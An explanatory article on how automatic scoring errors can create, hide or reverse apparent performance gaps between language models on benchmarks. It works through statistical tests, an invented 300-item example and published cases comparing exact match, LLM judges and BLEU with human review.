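# Comparing two language models when automatic scores and manual review disagree

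## What does it mean to say that one model outperforms another on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure the abilities of a language model (a program that generates text, such as those behind chatbots). The test set of MATH, a widely used benchmark, has 5,000 mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks. The model answers every item, each answer is marked right or wrong, and the score is the percentage marked right. A company that says its new model outperforms a rival usually means that the model scored higher on one or more benchmarks.

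When we say that one model outperforms another on a benchmark, we infer first that the model with more answers marked correct actually gave more correct answers, and second that it would also do better on similar new questions. Ordinary statistical tests deal only with the second inference.

### Scorers and manual review

A single benchmark run can produce thousands of answers, so an automatic procedure, called a scorer, does most of the marking. The scorer can be a string match, which compares the answer's text with a stored reference answer, or a test suite, which runs the code the model wrote and accepts it if the tests pass. It can also be a judge, which is another language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict, often using a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark.

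Even the simplest scorer involves choices. In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) asked three small open models trivia questions and counted an answer as right when its word overlap with the reference answer scored above 0.3. A different cut-off would have changed all three models' scores for the same answers.

In manual review, people read the outputs and decide whether they are right. Reviewers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes, but their decisions are the reference for checking an automatic scorer. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample of outputs. It counts this among the most important changes in procedure when evaluators move from human to automatic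 grading.

A model's true accuracy is the share of items it gets right by the standard the comparison is meant to use. Its automatic score is the share that the scorer marks right. The two can differ because the scorer may reject a right answer (an undercount) or accept a wrong one (an overcount). In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), for example, a strict string match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The apparent gap between two models, which a leaderboard shows, is the difference between their automatic scores. The true gap, which the leaderboard's readers want to know, is the difference between their true accuracies.

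True accuracy also depends on how the researchers ran the model. In Ulmer's tests, MPT scored 49% and Mistral 37% under default settings. When the prompt's wording, its worked examples and the text-generation settings varied at random from question to question, MPT scored 30% and Mistral 33%, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated runs. A claim that one model outperforms another therefore holds for stated conditions, which the rest of this argument takes as fixed.

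### The claim as a hypothesis test

Even if every mark is correct, a gap in scores can come from luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have included, and another selection might have suited the other model better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the score estimates the model's accuracy over that population. For right-or-wrong marks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of questions. A model that scores 70% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

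Some people who quote a benchmark score mean only the model's performance on the fixed questions in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, the US standards institute, 2026) calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims that one model is better at mathematics or coding are about generalized accuracy.

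To test whether one model outperforms another, statisticians start from the null hypothesis that the two models have equal true accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. People often misread it as the probability that the models are equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misreadings of these terms, point out that it cannot be that probability because it is computed on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true.

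By convention, researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With this cut-off, about 5% of comparisons between equally accurate models would produce a "significant" gap by chance (the false-positive rate). A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate the interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of uses.

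Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. Under plausible assumptions about how much two models' results vary from question to question, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 percentage points with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

### A comparison on 300 items

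In an invented example with numbers of ordinary size, models A and B are tested on a benchmark of 300 items. The scorer marks A right on 210 items (70%) and B right on 190 (63.3%), an apparent gap of 20 items, or 6.7 percentage points. It marks both models right on 160 items and both wrong on 60. Of the other 80 items, it marks only A right on 50 and only B right on 30.

The usual test for a paired comparison like this one, where both models answer the same items, is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the 80 items on which the marks differ. If the models were equally accurate, each of those items would be as likely to favour B as A, and the 80 should split roughly evenly, like 80 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b items for A alone and c items for B alone, it is

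χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.

If the two models were equally accurate, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A value of 5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this lopsided about once in 40 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 12.5 points, so A outperforms B on the usual criterion.

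Analysts use two variants of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives a test statistic of 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.03. When the models differ on only a few items, the chi-square curve is a poor approximation and an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the exact version with a set of 20 items, where one method succeeds on 8 items that the other fails and fails on 1 that the other gets right. The exact p-value is about 0.04.

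The comparison leaves out the 220 items on which A and B have the same mark because they give no evidence about which model is better. Raschka's *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with two models that score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 test cases, a difference of 10 cases. If the cases that only one model gets right split 11 to 1, the p-value is 0.0039. If they split 25 to 15, the scores are the same but the p-value is 0.11, and the data don't support a claim that one model is better.

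Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If an analyst knew only the totals, 210 and 190, and treated them as results from two unrelated sets of questions, the p-value would be about 0.08 and the comparison would count as inconclusive. The paired test is more sensitive because, as Miller notes, questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared variation. This requires results for each question. When only overall accuracy is public, analysts have to use an unpaired test, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes one for that reason.

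Now suppose people read all 600 answers and agree with the scorer on everything except 20 of the 50 items it marked correct for A alone. On those 20, B's answer was also right. Perhaps B wrote "one half" where the stored answer was 0.5, or put the correct number in the middle of a sentence, where the string match didn't detect it.

| Items on which | By the scorer | After manual review |
|---|---|---|
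| both models are right | 160 | 180 |
| only A is right | 50 | 30 |
| only B is right | 30 | 30 |
| both models are wrong | 60 | 60 |
| **Total right for A** | 210 | 210 |
| **Total right for B** | 190 | 210 |

The split is now 30 to 30, so the gap and the test statistic are both zero. The scorer was right about 580 of the 600 answers, or nearly 97%, which most people would consider good. Its 20 mistakes produced the whole apparent advantage because they were all on the same model's answers.

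### Sampling error and measurement error

Sampling error and measurement error can both distort a comparison like this. Sampling error comes from having too few items, so the 300 questions may happen to suit one model better than a larger set would. Measurement error comes from wrong marks. McNemar's test accounts only for sampling error, because its input is the list of marks and it can't detect whether, say, 20 of them are wrong.

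The p-value of 0.025 was also calculated correctly. It is good evidence that this scorer marks A right more often than it marks B right, which is true in the example, but the calculation does not show that A is right more often. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, and a small one does not show which assumption has failed. Using automatic scores to test for a difference in true accuracy assumes, among other things, that the scorer's mistakes do not favour either model. In the example that assumption was false, and the null hypothesis was consistent with everything the reviewers found.

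Manual review corrects wrong marks but does not reduce sampling error. Even after the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B extends about 5 points in either direction, so 300 items are too few to tell whether one model is somewhat better on the wider population of questions.

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but does not correct the scorer's wrong marks. If every number in the example were ten times larger, the scorer would credit 500 items to A alone and 300 to B alone out of 3,000. The test statistic would rise from 5 to 50 and the p-value would fall below one in a billion, while the true gap would still be zero. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise concludes that, on benchmarks that use a judge, collecting more items overcomes the error from sampling items but not the error from the judge. In simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines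 Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ordinary 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the variation due to the choice of prompt and judge stayed the same.

Running the scorer again does little to correct its errors. A string match gives the same verdict every time. A judge's verdict may vary, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* divides a judge's error into variation between runs and systematic error. Averaging over many runs reduces the variation but not the systematic error. If a judge regularly rejects B's way of phrasing a correct answer, averaging will not fix that.

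That leaves manual review, which takes a lot of labor. Checking both models' answers to the MATH test set means reading 10,000 solutions, many of them long, and the work starts again with every new model. Automatic scoring takes very little effort. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs a way to test the true gap when only the apparent gap is easy to observe.

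## How can scoring errors create a gap between two equally good models?

In the 300-item example, 20 scoring errors produced the whole apparent gap because they were all on model B's answers. A short formula gives the size of this effect for any two models, as long as the scorer marks each answer as either right or wrong.

### The score formula

Let t be a model's true accuracy, f the share of its right answers that the scorer rejects (the undercount rate), and g the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts (the overcount rate). Statisticians usually quote sensitivity, 1 − f, which is the share of right answers the scorer accepts, and specificity, 1 − g, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

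A share t of the model's answers are right, and the scorer accepts a fraction 1 − f of them. The other 1 − t are wrong, and the scorer accepts a fraction g of those. The expected score is therefore

s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)g.

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, and the scorer rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the model gets 54 points from right answers and 8 from wrong ones, for a score of 62%. The scorer has mismarked 14% of the outputs, but the score is off by two points because the 6 points lost to wrong rejections offset most of the 8 gained from wrong acceptances. If the error rates f and g are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy t, and some correction methods do this.

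Writing the formula once for model A and once for model B and subtracting gives the apparent gap:

s_A − s_B = (t_A − t_B) − (t_A f_A − t_B f_B) + [(1 − t_A)g_A − (1 − t_B)g_B].

The apparent gap equals the true gap, minus the difference in undercounted answers, plus the difference in overcounted answers, all as shares of the benchmark. In the 300-item example, the true gap and the difference in overcounted answers are both zero, so the difference in undercounted answers accounts for the whole apparent gap of 20/300, or 6.7 points.

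*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses the same accounting to compare two prompts. It cites earlier work on misclassified patients, by Bross in 1954 and by Copeland and colleagues in 1977, as having the same structure. Epidemiologists encountered this problem early because they compare disease rates in two groups using diagnoses that are sometimes wrong.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

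Suppose model A answers 75% of questions correctly and model B 65%, and the scorer rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A scores 67.5 + 2.5 = 70%, and B scores 58.5 + 3.5 = 62%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. A's score falls by five points and B's by three because A has more right answers that can be rejected and fewer wrong answers that can be accepted.

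When f and g are the same for both models, the decomposition collapses to

s_A − s_B = (1 − f − g)(t_A − t_B).

The factor 1 − f − g is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 as a rating for diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that is equally likely to accept wrong and right answers. Here it is 0.8.

Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, worked through this relationship for disease rates in two populations and got the same factor of 0.8 with 10% errors in each direction. They found the result somewhat reassuring because the apparent difference between the groups could never exceed the true one, and it would point the same way as long as each error rate stayed below 50%. An evaluator using such a scorer would understate a gap between two models rather than exaggerate it.

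The shrinkage does reduce statistical power. With the numbers above, an unpaired comparison needs about two-thirds more items to detect the 8-point apparent gap than to detect the true 10-point gap with error-free scoring.

J is also a better guide to a scorer's usefulness here than the share of outputs it marks correctly. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of the time. A scorer that accepts every answer marks about 90% of outputs correctly, but its J is 0 and it gives both models a score of 100%. A scorer with sensitivity and specificity of 85% marks only 85% of outputs correctly, but it preserves 70% of any true gap between the models. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators who want to compare models should choose judges by J, or equivalently by the average of sensitivity and specificity.

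A scorer with the same error rates for both models also pulls each model's score towards a fixed point, g/(f + g). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (g) and rejects 10% of right ones (f), which puts the fixed point at 75%. The judge overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates the accuracy of models above it.

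### Unequal error rates create a gap

Suppose A and B both answer 70% of questions correctly, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. It rejects 5% of A's correct answers and 25% of B's, perhaps because B tends to surround its answers with explanation. A then scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% and B scores 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, a 14-point gap between two equally good models.

The scorer still marks 89.5% of the two models' combined outputs correctly, but it is wrong on 3.5% of A's outputs and 17.5% of B's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* explains that a low pooled error protects a comparison only if it also implies that the scorer's bias is the same for both models.

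As in the 300-item example, adding items makes the wrong conclusion firmer. The unpaired test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[s_A(1 − s_A)/n + s_B(1 − s_B)/n].

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its z value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 300 items per model, the standard error is about 4 points, so the measured 14-point gap has a z value of about 3.5. With 3,000 items per model, the standard error is about 1.25 points and z is about 11. The 95% confidence interval for the gap narrows from roughly 6–22 points to 11.5–16.5 points, so it excludes the true gap of zero by a wider margin.

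Two equally good models can get different scores even when J is the same for both. Suppose the scorer rejects 5% of A's right answers and accepts 25% of its wrong ones, while for B the rates are 25% and 5%. J is 0.7 for both models, but if both are truly at 70%, A scores 74% and B scores 54%. The shrinkage rule requires f and g each to be the same for both models, not just their sum.

### Differential and non-differential error

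Epidemiologists call a measurement error differential when it depends on the group as well as on the true outcome. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) defines an error as non-differential if, once we know a person's true outcome and any other measured characteristics, knowing their group doesn't help predict the measurement. For language models, this means that the scorer is equally likely to accept a right answer whether A or B wrote it, and the same holds for a wrong answer.

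*Information bias*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives firefighters as an example of differential error. Firefighters are likely to undergo more medical screening than the general population, so studies could find more prostate cancer among them even if the job did not cause any. Differential errors can bias a comparison in either direction.

Scoring errors may not cancel just because they affect every model, though researchers often say they do. Gullen and colleagues' reassuring result required that error rates be the same in both populations and that errors about disease be independent of errors about which group a person belonged to. They did not analyse dependent errors and suspected that no simple relationship would hold for them. VanderWeele and Li observe that people still justify ignoring measurement error by assuming that it biases results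 towards zero, and that this assumption can fail dramatically when the error is differential.

If a scorer makes errors at the same rate for two equally good models, the errors create no gap on average, but they can still create one in a single comparison. IARC points out that random error can push an individual study's result away from zero. Suppose two models each give 210 right answers out of 300, and the scorer independently rejects each right answer with a probability of 10%. It will reject about 21 answers from each model, but the two counts will typically differ by around 6, which is a false gap of 2 percentage points. This gap tends to shrink as the benchmark grows, while a gap caused by different error rates does not.

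Researchers can test whether scoring errors differ between the conditions being compared. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of language models, the scoring procedure drifted over time. Balancing early and late verdicts across the experimental conditions could not show that the procedure treated those conditions alike, so the researchers specified their tests in advance and ran them on 31,980 judgements. They found no significant evidence that the drift affected the conditions differently (p = 0.12). A separate test on a measure the study calls grounding found a difference between conditions (p = 0.000025).

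### When the better model scores lower

If A is truly better, the scores reverse the order when the scorer's net deduction from A exceeds its net deduction from B by more than the true gap:

(t_A f_A − t_B f_B) − [(1 − t_A)g_A − (1 − t_B)g_B] > t_A − t_B.

If the scorer accepts no wrong answers, the condition for the order to reverse simplifies to (1 − f_A)/(1 − f_B) < t_B/t_A. Suppose A's true accuracy is 75% and B's is 65%, and the scorer accepts 95% of B's right answers. B then scores 61.75%, and A scores lower than B if the scorer accepts fewer than about 82% of A's right answers. At 80%, for example, A scores 60%. If the error rates are the same for both models, the order can reverse only if f and g add up to more than 100%.

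Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data by comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. This is a multiple-choice benchmark, so each model's true accuracy could be calculated from the answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

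| Subject | True gap | Gap by Mistral Large | Gap by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In mathematics the models were nearly tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%, but both judges scored Qwen 2.5 higher, and both 95% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted about 95% of Qwen's correct answers and 89% of Gemma's, and that six-point difference in sensitivity was enough to produce a statistically significant gap between the models.

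In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges ranked it well behind Qwen. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Mistral Large's error rates, the decomposition subtracts 18.6 points for the difference in undercounting and 1.8 for the difference in overcounting from the true gap of +4.8, which gives about −15.6. The observed gap was −12.7, which differs because Fiedler estimated the error rates on one set of questions and the scores on another.

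Two of the eight judged gaps match the true gap almost exactly, both by luck. In law, Mistral Large scored the models at 72.3% and 69.8% when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%, so it happened to overstate both by about 39 points. Its J was below 0.2 for both models, so if its error rates had been the same for both, the true 2.6-point gap would have shrunk to less than half a point. In engineering, the same judge accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and it inflated Gemma's lead to 9.3 points.

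The error rates in this study are probably higher than in most evaluations. The judges worked out each question themselves without an answer key, and some of the "undercounts" may be correct letters reached through bad reasoning. Even so, a modest difference in error rates was enough to make the near-tie in mathematics misleading.

### The tipping point

An evaluator who has only the two scores can still ask how far apart the error rates must be for the true gap to be zero. If both models have true accuracy t, the true gap drops out of the decomposition and the apparent gap is

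s_A − s_B = t(f_B − f_A) + (1 − t)(g_A − g_B).

In the 300-item example, model A scored 70% and model B scored 63.3%. If the scorer makes only undercounts and accepts all of A's right answers, it must reject 9.5% of B's right answers for the models to be equal. If it rejects 5% of A's, it must reject 14% of B's. If it makes only overcounts and accepts none of B's wrong answers, it must accept 18% of A's. When both kinds of error contribute, each can be smaller. For example, both models would truly be at 66.7% if the scorer rejected 5% of B's right answers and accepted 10% of A's wrong ones, with no other mistakes.

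VanderWeele and Li give a rule that does not require knowing t. Two models can be equally accurate only if the ratio of their sensitivities or the ratio of their overcount rates is at least as large as the ratio of their scores. The score ratio here is 70/63.3, or about 1.105, so if the models are equally accurate, the scorer must be at least 10.5% more likely to accept A's right answers than B's, or at least 10.5% more likely to accept A's wrong answers than B's. Meeting this condition is not enough to explain the gap. For example, overcount rates of 1.2% and 1.0% have a ratio of 1.2, but they would change the gap by less than a tenth of a point.

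The same result gives a minimum for the true difference. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the scorer is at most 1.05 times as likely to accept A's answers as B's, for right and wrong answers alike. If the scorer is also more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, A's true accuracy is at least 1.105/1.05 ≈ 1.05 times B's, where 1.105 is the ratio of A's score to B's. This minimum doesn't account for sampling error.

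It takes far fewer corrected marks to make the result non-significant than to close the gap. In the example, the scorer marked only A right on 50 items and only B right on 30. If reviewers found that B was also right on three of those 50 items, correcting those three marks out of 600 would change the split to 47 to 30. McNemar's statistic would fall from 5 to 3.75 and the p-value would rise to about 0.053, above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

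### Why the errors matter most near the top

In the formula for equally good models, t multiplies the difference in undercount rates and 1 − t multiplies the difference in overcount rates. If the undercount rates differ by 5 points, the false gap is 1.5 points when both models are truly at 30% and 4.75 points when both are at 95%. If the overcount rates differ by 5 points instead, the false gap is 3.5 points at 30% and 0.25 points at 95%. Fiedler derives the same weighting for scores that an analyst has corrected with another model's error rates, so above 50% accuracy, a difference in sensitivity distorts the corrected scores more than an equal difference in specificity.

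Medical screening usually looks for rare conditions, so *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a statistical study of screening errors, found that false positives caused most of the bias, especially the difference in false-positive rates between the groups.

Near the top of a benchmark, true gaps are also small, because no model can exceed 100%. Suppose A is truly at 97% and B at 95%, and the scorer rejects 4% of A's right answers and 1% of B's. A then scores 93.1% and B scores 94.1%, so the three-point difference in rejection rates reverses their order. If the models were truly at 52% and 50%, the same rejection rates would shrink A's lead to about 0.4 points but not reverse it, and leads in that range can be much larger.

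Right answers marked wrong also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. If the scorer rejects 5% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, compared with nearly half for a model whose true accuracy is 95%. If model A scores 94% and model B scores 92%, they would be equally good if the scorer accepted B's right answers only about 2% less often than A's.

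## Why does answer matching undercount some models more than others?

A string match accepts a correct answer only in a form that the scorer's designers expected, so the undercount rate depends partly on how a model writes. Some models give only the answer, while others put it in a full sentence, set it in bold or follow it with a paragraph of background, and any of these habits can lead the scorer to mark a correct answer wrong.

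### Machine translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem long before modern chatbots. Their standard score was BLEU, introduced in 2002, which counts how many of a translation's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in human reference translations, and penalises translations that are too short. BLEU gives a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong mark, but it also depends on matching text.

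In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that human judges rated best ranked only sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) examined why in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*. The other six entries were all statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. The top-rated entry was partly human work, because English speakers had chosen among the machine's candidate phrases and edited the result. In one sentence it used "will not attend" where a reference translation had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". BLEU gives no credit for synonyms that are missing from the references. Among the six statistical systems, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each translation preserved, but only 14% when the seventh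 entry was included.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared fully automatic systems, since an entry with human editors is an unusual competitor. They tested Systran, a rule-based translation program, against two statistical systems, one trained on a large French-English corpus and the other on 1/64 of it. They chose the second because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 sentences for fluency and preserved meaning. Their ratings showed that BLEU "vastly underestimates" the quality of the rule-based system. The test sentences came from the same corpus as the training text, so the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had probably picked up the phrasing of the references.

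Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems with similar methods, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. The score formula leads to the same advice, because similar systems should have similar undercount rates, and equal error rates shrink the gap between two systems' scores without reversing it.

Translation metrics and people still disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested commercial models on translation from English into two West African languages. For Hausa, all five automatic metrics ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first on 2,500 sentences. On 10,000 sentences, its BLEU lead over GPT-4o Mini was small (14.91 to 14.50) but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Three raters who read the translations of 50 sentences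 preferred GPT-4o Mini, scoring it 4.46 out of 5 against 4.19 for Claude. GPT-4o Mini also received 59% of their votes for the best system, compared with 28% for Claude.

GPT-4o Mini's lead is uncertain because it is based on only fifty sentences and the study reports no significance test for the human scores. The significant BLEU result doesn't remove this uncertainty, since BLEU measures only how closely the translations match the references. Some Hausa nouns have several valid plurals, and a translation that uses a different one from the reference scores lower on BLEU.

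For Fongbe, BLEU, the character-based metric chrF++ and the raters all ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first. First place was easy to identify, since the raters gave Gemini 2.20 and both Claude and GPT-4o Mini about 1.0. The study reports a perfect rank correlation, but its own lists have Claude and GPT-4o Mini in opposite orders for second and third place. The reference translations were also poor. A check of 50 reference pairs found an average quality of 2.94 out of 5, and the faults included a Chinese sentence in place of a Fongbe one, which no model could match by translating well.

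### Exact match and InstructGPT

The best-documented case with language models comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested 12 systems on 301 questions drawn at random from the test set of NQ-open, a benchmark of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Ten of the systems search Wikipedia and write an answer from the passages they find. The other two were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which answered from memory. The zero-shot version saw only the question, and the few-shot version first saw 64 example questions with their answers.

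The usual scorer for this benchmark is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals one of the reference answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The 12 systems gave 1,490 different answers to the 301 questions, and two of the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, using a search engine to help. They did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers, or 13.6%, and a third person decided those.

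| System | Exact match (%) | Manual review (%) | Right answers that exact match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR2 | 53.2 | 73.1 | 73% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 74% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 78% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 45% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 18% |

The last column is the second divided by the third. This ratio is valid because the researchers added every answer they accepted to the reference list and then rescored the systems, so any answer that had matched before still counted as correct.

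R2-D2, one of the search systems, led zero-shot InstructGPT by 40 points on exact match, but manual review scored both at 71.4%. Exact match had rejected about a quarter of R2-D2's correct answers and more than four-fifths of InstructGPT's. EMDR2 had the highest exact-match score, 19 points ahead of few-shot InstructGPT, but manual review put it 2.7 points behind.

Kamalloo and colleagues describe few-shot InstructGPT as the new state of the art on this benchmark, but its 2.7-point lead is weak evidence for that. The lead is eight questions out of 301 (228 correct, or 75.8%, against 220, or 73.1%). McNemar's test also needs the number of questions that only one of the two systems got right, b + c, which the paper does not give. With a difference of eight, the test statistic is 64 / (b + c), which reaches 3.84 (p = 0.05) only if the systems differed on 16 questions or fewer. A system that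 searches Wikipedia and a model that answers from memory would almost certainly differ on more than that. If they differed on 40, the p-value would be about 0.21. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 115, and the p-value would be about 0.45.

The data therefore show that EMDR2's 19-point lead came from the scorer, but not which model was better. An unpaired test on the exact-match scores gives a z value of about 4.9 (p roughly one in a million) for that lead, even though manual review did not confirm it.

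Giving InstructGPT 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points, from 12.6% to 33.9%, but raised its manual-review score by only 4.4 points. Most of the exact-match gain came from the model learning to answer as briefly as the reference answers do.

### The right answers that exact match missed

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. In 50.3% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference but was worded differently, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" where the reference was "B. R. Ambedkar", or "citizens" where it was "ordinary citizens". This group includes answers that contained the reference word for word inside a longer explanation, which made up 10.1% of the 493. For example, one answer was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", and the reference was "1995".

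Another 20.6% were answers to questions that have many correct answers, but the benchmark listed only a few of them. The United States Postal Service is a valid example of a US government monopoly, but it was not on the list. In 15.0%, the model's answer was more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "July 4, 1960" against "1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. For example, the benchmark gave K'iche as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so a model that correctly answered Mestizos was marked wrong.

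An incomplete list of reference answers lowers every system's score, but it has a larger effect on systems whose wording differs from that of the people who wrote the list. Many of the search systems learned to answer from this benchmark's own training questions or copied short phrases from Wikipedia, which is also where the reference answers came from, whereas InstructGPT wrote sentences. Longer answers have more ways to differ from the reference, and exact match marks an answer wrong for a single difference.

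The researchers also tried three automatic judges, which compare meaning instead of text. These were BEM (a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers), InstructGPT itself and GPT-4. Of the 493 right answers that exact match had missed, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. But the judges also made a new mistake by accepting some wrong answers. People had marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers as wrong, and 47 of those contained details that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

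Long answers lost marks under exact match, but the InstructGPT judge gave some of them credit they did not deserve. It scored the zero-shot version at 77.1% and the few-shot version at 67.8%, although people had placed the zero-shot version 4.4 points behind. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but they may still err more for some models than for others.

The other ten systems kept roughly the same order. Among them, EMDR2 ranked first under exact match and tied for first under manual review, and DPR ranked last under both, but EviGen fell from third to sixth. BEM and the InstructGPT judge also ranked these ten much as people did. Most of the disagreement involved the two systems that wrote in a different style. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation with manual review (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.23 for exact match and 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge.

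Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise on 444 older questions from CuratedTREC 2002, where the reference answers are regular expressions (search patterns that can match several wordings). Scoring with these patterns still undercounted correct answers by about 10 points on average, but it ranked the seven systems in the same order as human reviewers did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. A more tolerant match that undercounts every system by a similar amount has little effect on the ranking.

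### Two other tests of factual questions

The pattern also appears without chatbots. In EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for question-answering programs of limited size, organisers scored entries by exact match against up to five reference answers, then had three raters read the top systems' answers. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that, among programs under 500 megabytes, an entry from University College London and Facebook beat one from the Korean company NAVER by 33.4% to 32.1% on exact match. The raters put NAVER ahead, judging 42.2% of its answers correct, compared with 39.4% for the other entry.

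Manual review raised NAVER's score by 32% of its original value and the London entry's by 18%. Their different methods may explain the gap. The London entry looked up the most similar question in a stored collection, which included the benchmark's own training questions, and returned the stored answer, so its answers were already worded in the benchmark's style. NAVER's entry copied phrases from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues advise that manual review may change the ranking of systems whose exact-match scores are within about a point of each other.

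*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a more generous rule for chatbots, accepting an answer if a reference answer appeared anywhere in it, and kept exact match for FiD, a search system. On 3,020 factual questions, FiD led ChatGPT-3.5 by 59.2% to 57.9% under these rules, but human reviewers put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead, at 73.0% to 68.9%. If the scores are treated as unpaired, the gap from matching is well within chance (z is about 1) and the gap from manual review is clearly significant (z is about 3.5), so manual review found a real difference that matching had hidden.

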